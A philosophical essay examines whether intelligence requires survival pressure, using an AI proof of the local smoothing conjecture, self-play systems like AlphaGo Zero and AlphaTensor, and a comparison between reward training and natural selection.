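OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One of them, the Kakeya conjecture, is about how little room it takes to turn a needle, and human mathematicians settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. The day after finding the proof, OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

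Large language models learn by predicting text and then by receiving rewards for good answers. They don't have to find food or keep a body working. So a system can be highly competent, at least in mathematics, without itself being under survival pressure. If intelligence means competence, the argument from precariousness is wrong about what intelligence requires.

In *LLMs don't know anything* (2024), Goddu, Noë and Thompson argued that a language model is a tool, like a map or an abacus. It performs our tasks and none of its own, and it doesn't know anything, just as a map doesn't know the way home. They also argued that prediction can't teach a system what causes what. Someone who sees green, yellow and red lights flash on a wall in a regular order can predict the next colour without knowing that they come from a traffic light outside, or what would change the sequence.

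The abacus comparison is now hard to accept as an explanation of competence, because a person using an abacus has to know how to do the calculation, and nobody knew how to prove the local smoothing conjecture. The argument about prediction is also limited, because a model that learns from rewards tries things and gets feedback on whether they worked, rather than only observing a sequence. Goddu and colleagues may still be right that the task was ours, since human mathematicians posed the problem and cared about the answer, and nothing in the proof shows that the model cared.

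*Sense-Making Reconsidered* presents the success of language models as a dilemma for the enactive view. Either these models make sense of the world without a living body, or competence with language does not require sense-making. Both options give up the idea that only living things can be this competent. The paper takes the first option, treating language models as a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker, partly because the second would undermine the claim that human thought is bound up with lived experience.

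That reason is not very strong, because human thought could depend on lived experience even if machines reach the same answers in another way. Similarly, birds fly by flapping their wings even though aeroplanes fly without flapping. The second option therefore seems safer, because it accepts what the models can do without assuming that anything matters to them.

A defender could also make a narrower claim, that survival pressure is necessary for *finding* problems rather than solving them. Pezzulo and Levin extend their definition in this direction, because organisms also set themselves new goals and take on new kinds of problem. The local smoothing proof does not refute this claim, since it settled a conjecture that was already 35 years old. OpenLife's agents were worse at finding problems than at solving them even though they had a budget to maintain, so their results are hardly evidence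 that having something at stake makes an agent good at finding problems.

### Borrowed experience

A more interesting reply to the counterexample is that language models learned from text written by people, and people evolved under survival pressure. Our ancestors had to find food and avoid danger, and the abilities they evolved eventually made mathematics possible. On this view, the models still depend indirectly on our ancestors' struggle to survive.

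This reply is plausible as history, since without organisms that had to feed themselves, there would probably have been no mathematicians and no text to learn from. But anyone who gives it accepts that intelligence only has to originate in beings that risk something, and that they can then pass it on to a system that risks nothing. They have therefore given up, at least for competence, the conclusion of the argument from precariousness, which was that a system that risks nothing can't be intelligent in the full sense.

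The reply can also become impossible to test, because people build every AI system and choose what it learns, so there will always be some human contribution to point to. To be testable, the reply has to specify what the models inherit. For example, they may depend on what people have written about needs and dangers. Researchers could check this by training two models of the same size, one on ordinary text and one on text that never mentions hunger, pain or death. If both did equally well at mathematics, their mathematical ability would not depend on this material.

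Another possibility is that the models inherit ways of reasoning that people developed because they had to survive. Removing some of the text would not test this, because every proof uses these methods. A better test would be to see whether a system can reach a comparable level without any human examples.

### Learning without human examples

Game-playing programs have done this in a small way. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules of Go, started with random play, and improved by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

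The researchers also trained a similar network on human games. It predicted human experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was playing better within a day. So a Go program does not need human examples, and copying people may even hold it back.

AlphaTensor, by Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), applied this approach to a mathematical problem. It treated the search for faster ways to multiply tables of numbers as a one-player game with a penalty for every extra step. Without starting from any known method, it found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables with 47 multiplications in arithmetic where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 counts as 0. The previous best was 49, using a method from 1969.

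These results count against the idea that a system must get its skill from creatures that had to survive. But the evidence is only partial, because people supplied the rules and defined success. The tasks were also far narrower than research mathematics, let alone everyday life.

Newer systems handle a wider range of tasks but rely more on human data. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe a language model that invents its own programming problems and tries to solve them, while other software runs the code to check the answers. The model did better on coding and mathematics than comparable models that had practised on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. But it had already learned from a huge amount of human text before it began inventing problems, so it does not answer the objection that such systems borrow their experience from people.

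A more decisive test would combine the two approaches by starting a system from random settings, with no human text, and rewarding it for proving statements it had made up itself. If it reached the level of a good mathematician, that would show that borrowed experience is not necessary for that level of competence. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the system might lack something that comes from survival, lack good examples, or need more computing than anyone could afford.

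### Is reward a form of survival?

A defender could also argue that the models did face survival pressure. Training strengthens what earns a reward and weakens what doesn't, which sounds a lot like natural selection.

The mathematics can be identical. Suppose 10 organisms of type A leave two offspring each and 90 of type B leave one each. Type A's share of the population rises from 10 per cent to 20 out of 110, or about 18 per cent. Now suppose a program gives answer A 10 per cent of the time and answer B 90 per cent of the time, and only A earns a reward. If training doubles the weight on A and then rescales both weights so that they add up to one, the probability of A becomes

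0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.18

More generally, in this kind of learning the new probability of answer *i* is

pᵢe^(ηrᵢ) / Σₖ pₖe^(ηrₖ)

where *p* is an answer's old probability, *r* is its reward and η sets the speed of learning. Replacing e^(ηr) with the average number of offspring turns this into the standard formula for selection between types that reproduce asexually. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, found a similar match for another simple learning rule. Language models are messier, because all their answers depend on the same set of numbers, so strengthening one answer also changes others.

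Training by reward is therefore a form of selection in a broad sense, but it selects among a program's answers, whereas survival selects among whole creatures. In the example, answer B becomes rarer while the program that gave it continues. When a creature starves in PolyWorld, everything else it could do is lost too. A model also doesn't use up rewards to keep running, so earning none brings it no closer to stopping, and it can work without rewards once training is over.

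Reward can also give much more information than survival. If an animal starves after 1,000 actions, its death does not show which action was the mistake, whereas a trainer can reward each attempt separately. Survival may also stop favouring improvement once organisms cope well enough, as in most of the PolyWorld populations, but a trainer can set harder problems when progress stalls. These differences may partly explain why training has produced models that can do mathematics and PolyWorld has not, although the models are also vastly larger and learned from human text.

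Some training does replace whole systems. In AlphaGo Zero, a new version of the network replaced the current best only if it won at least 55 per cent of their games. Its successor AlphaZero dropped this contest and kept updating a single network. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go Through Self-Play* (2018) that AlphaZero won 61 per cent of its games of Go against AlphaGo Zero. The two programs differed in other ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the contest, but it shows that a program can reach this level without having to beat its predecessor to stay in use.

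Developers also choose between finished models and drop the ones that perform badly, as manufacturers do with kettles. One could call this survival pressure, but if it is enough to put something at stake for a system, then kettles have something at stake too.
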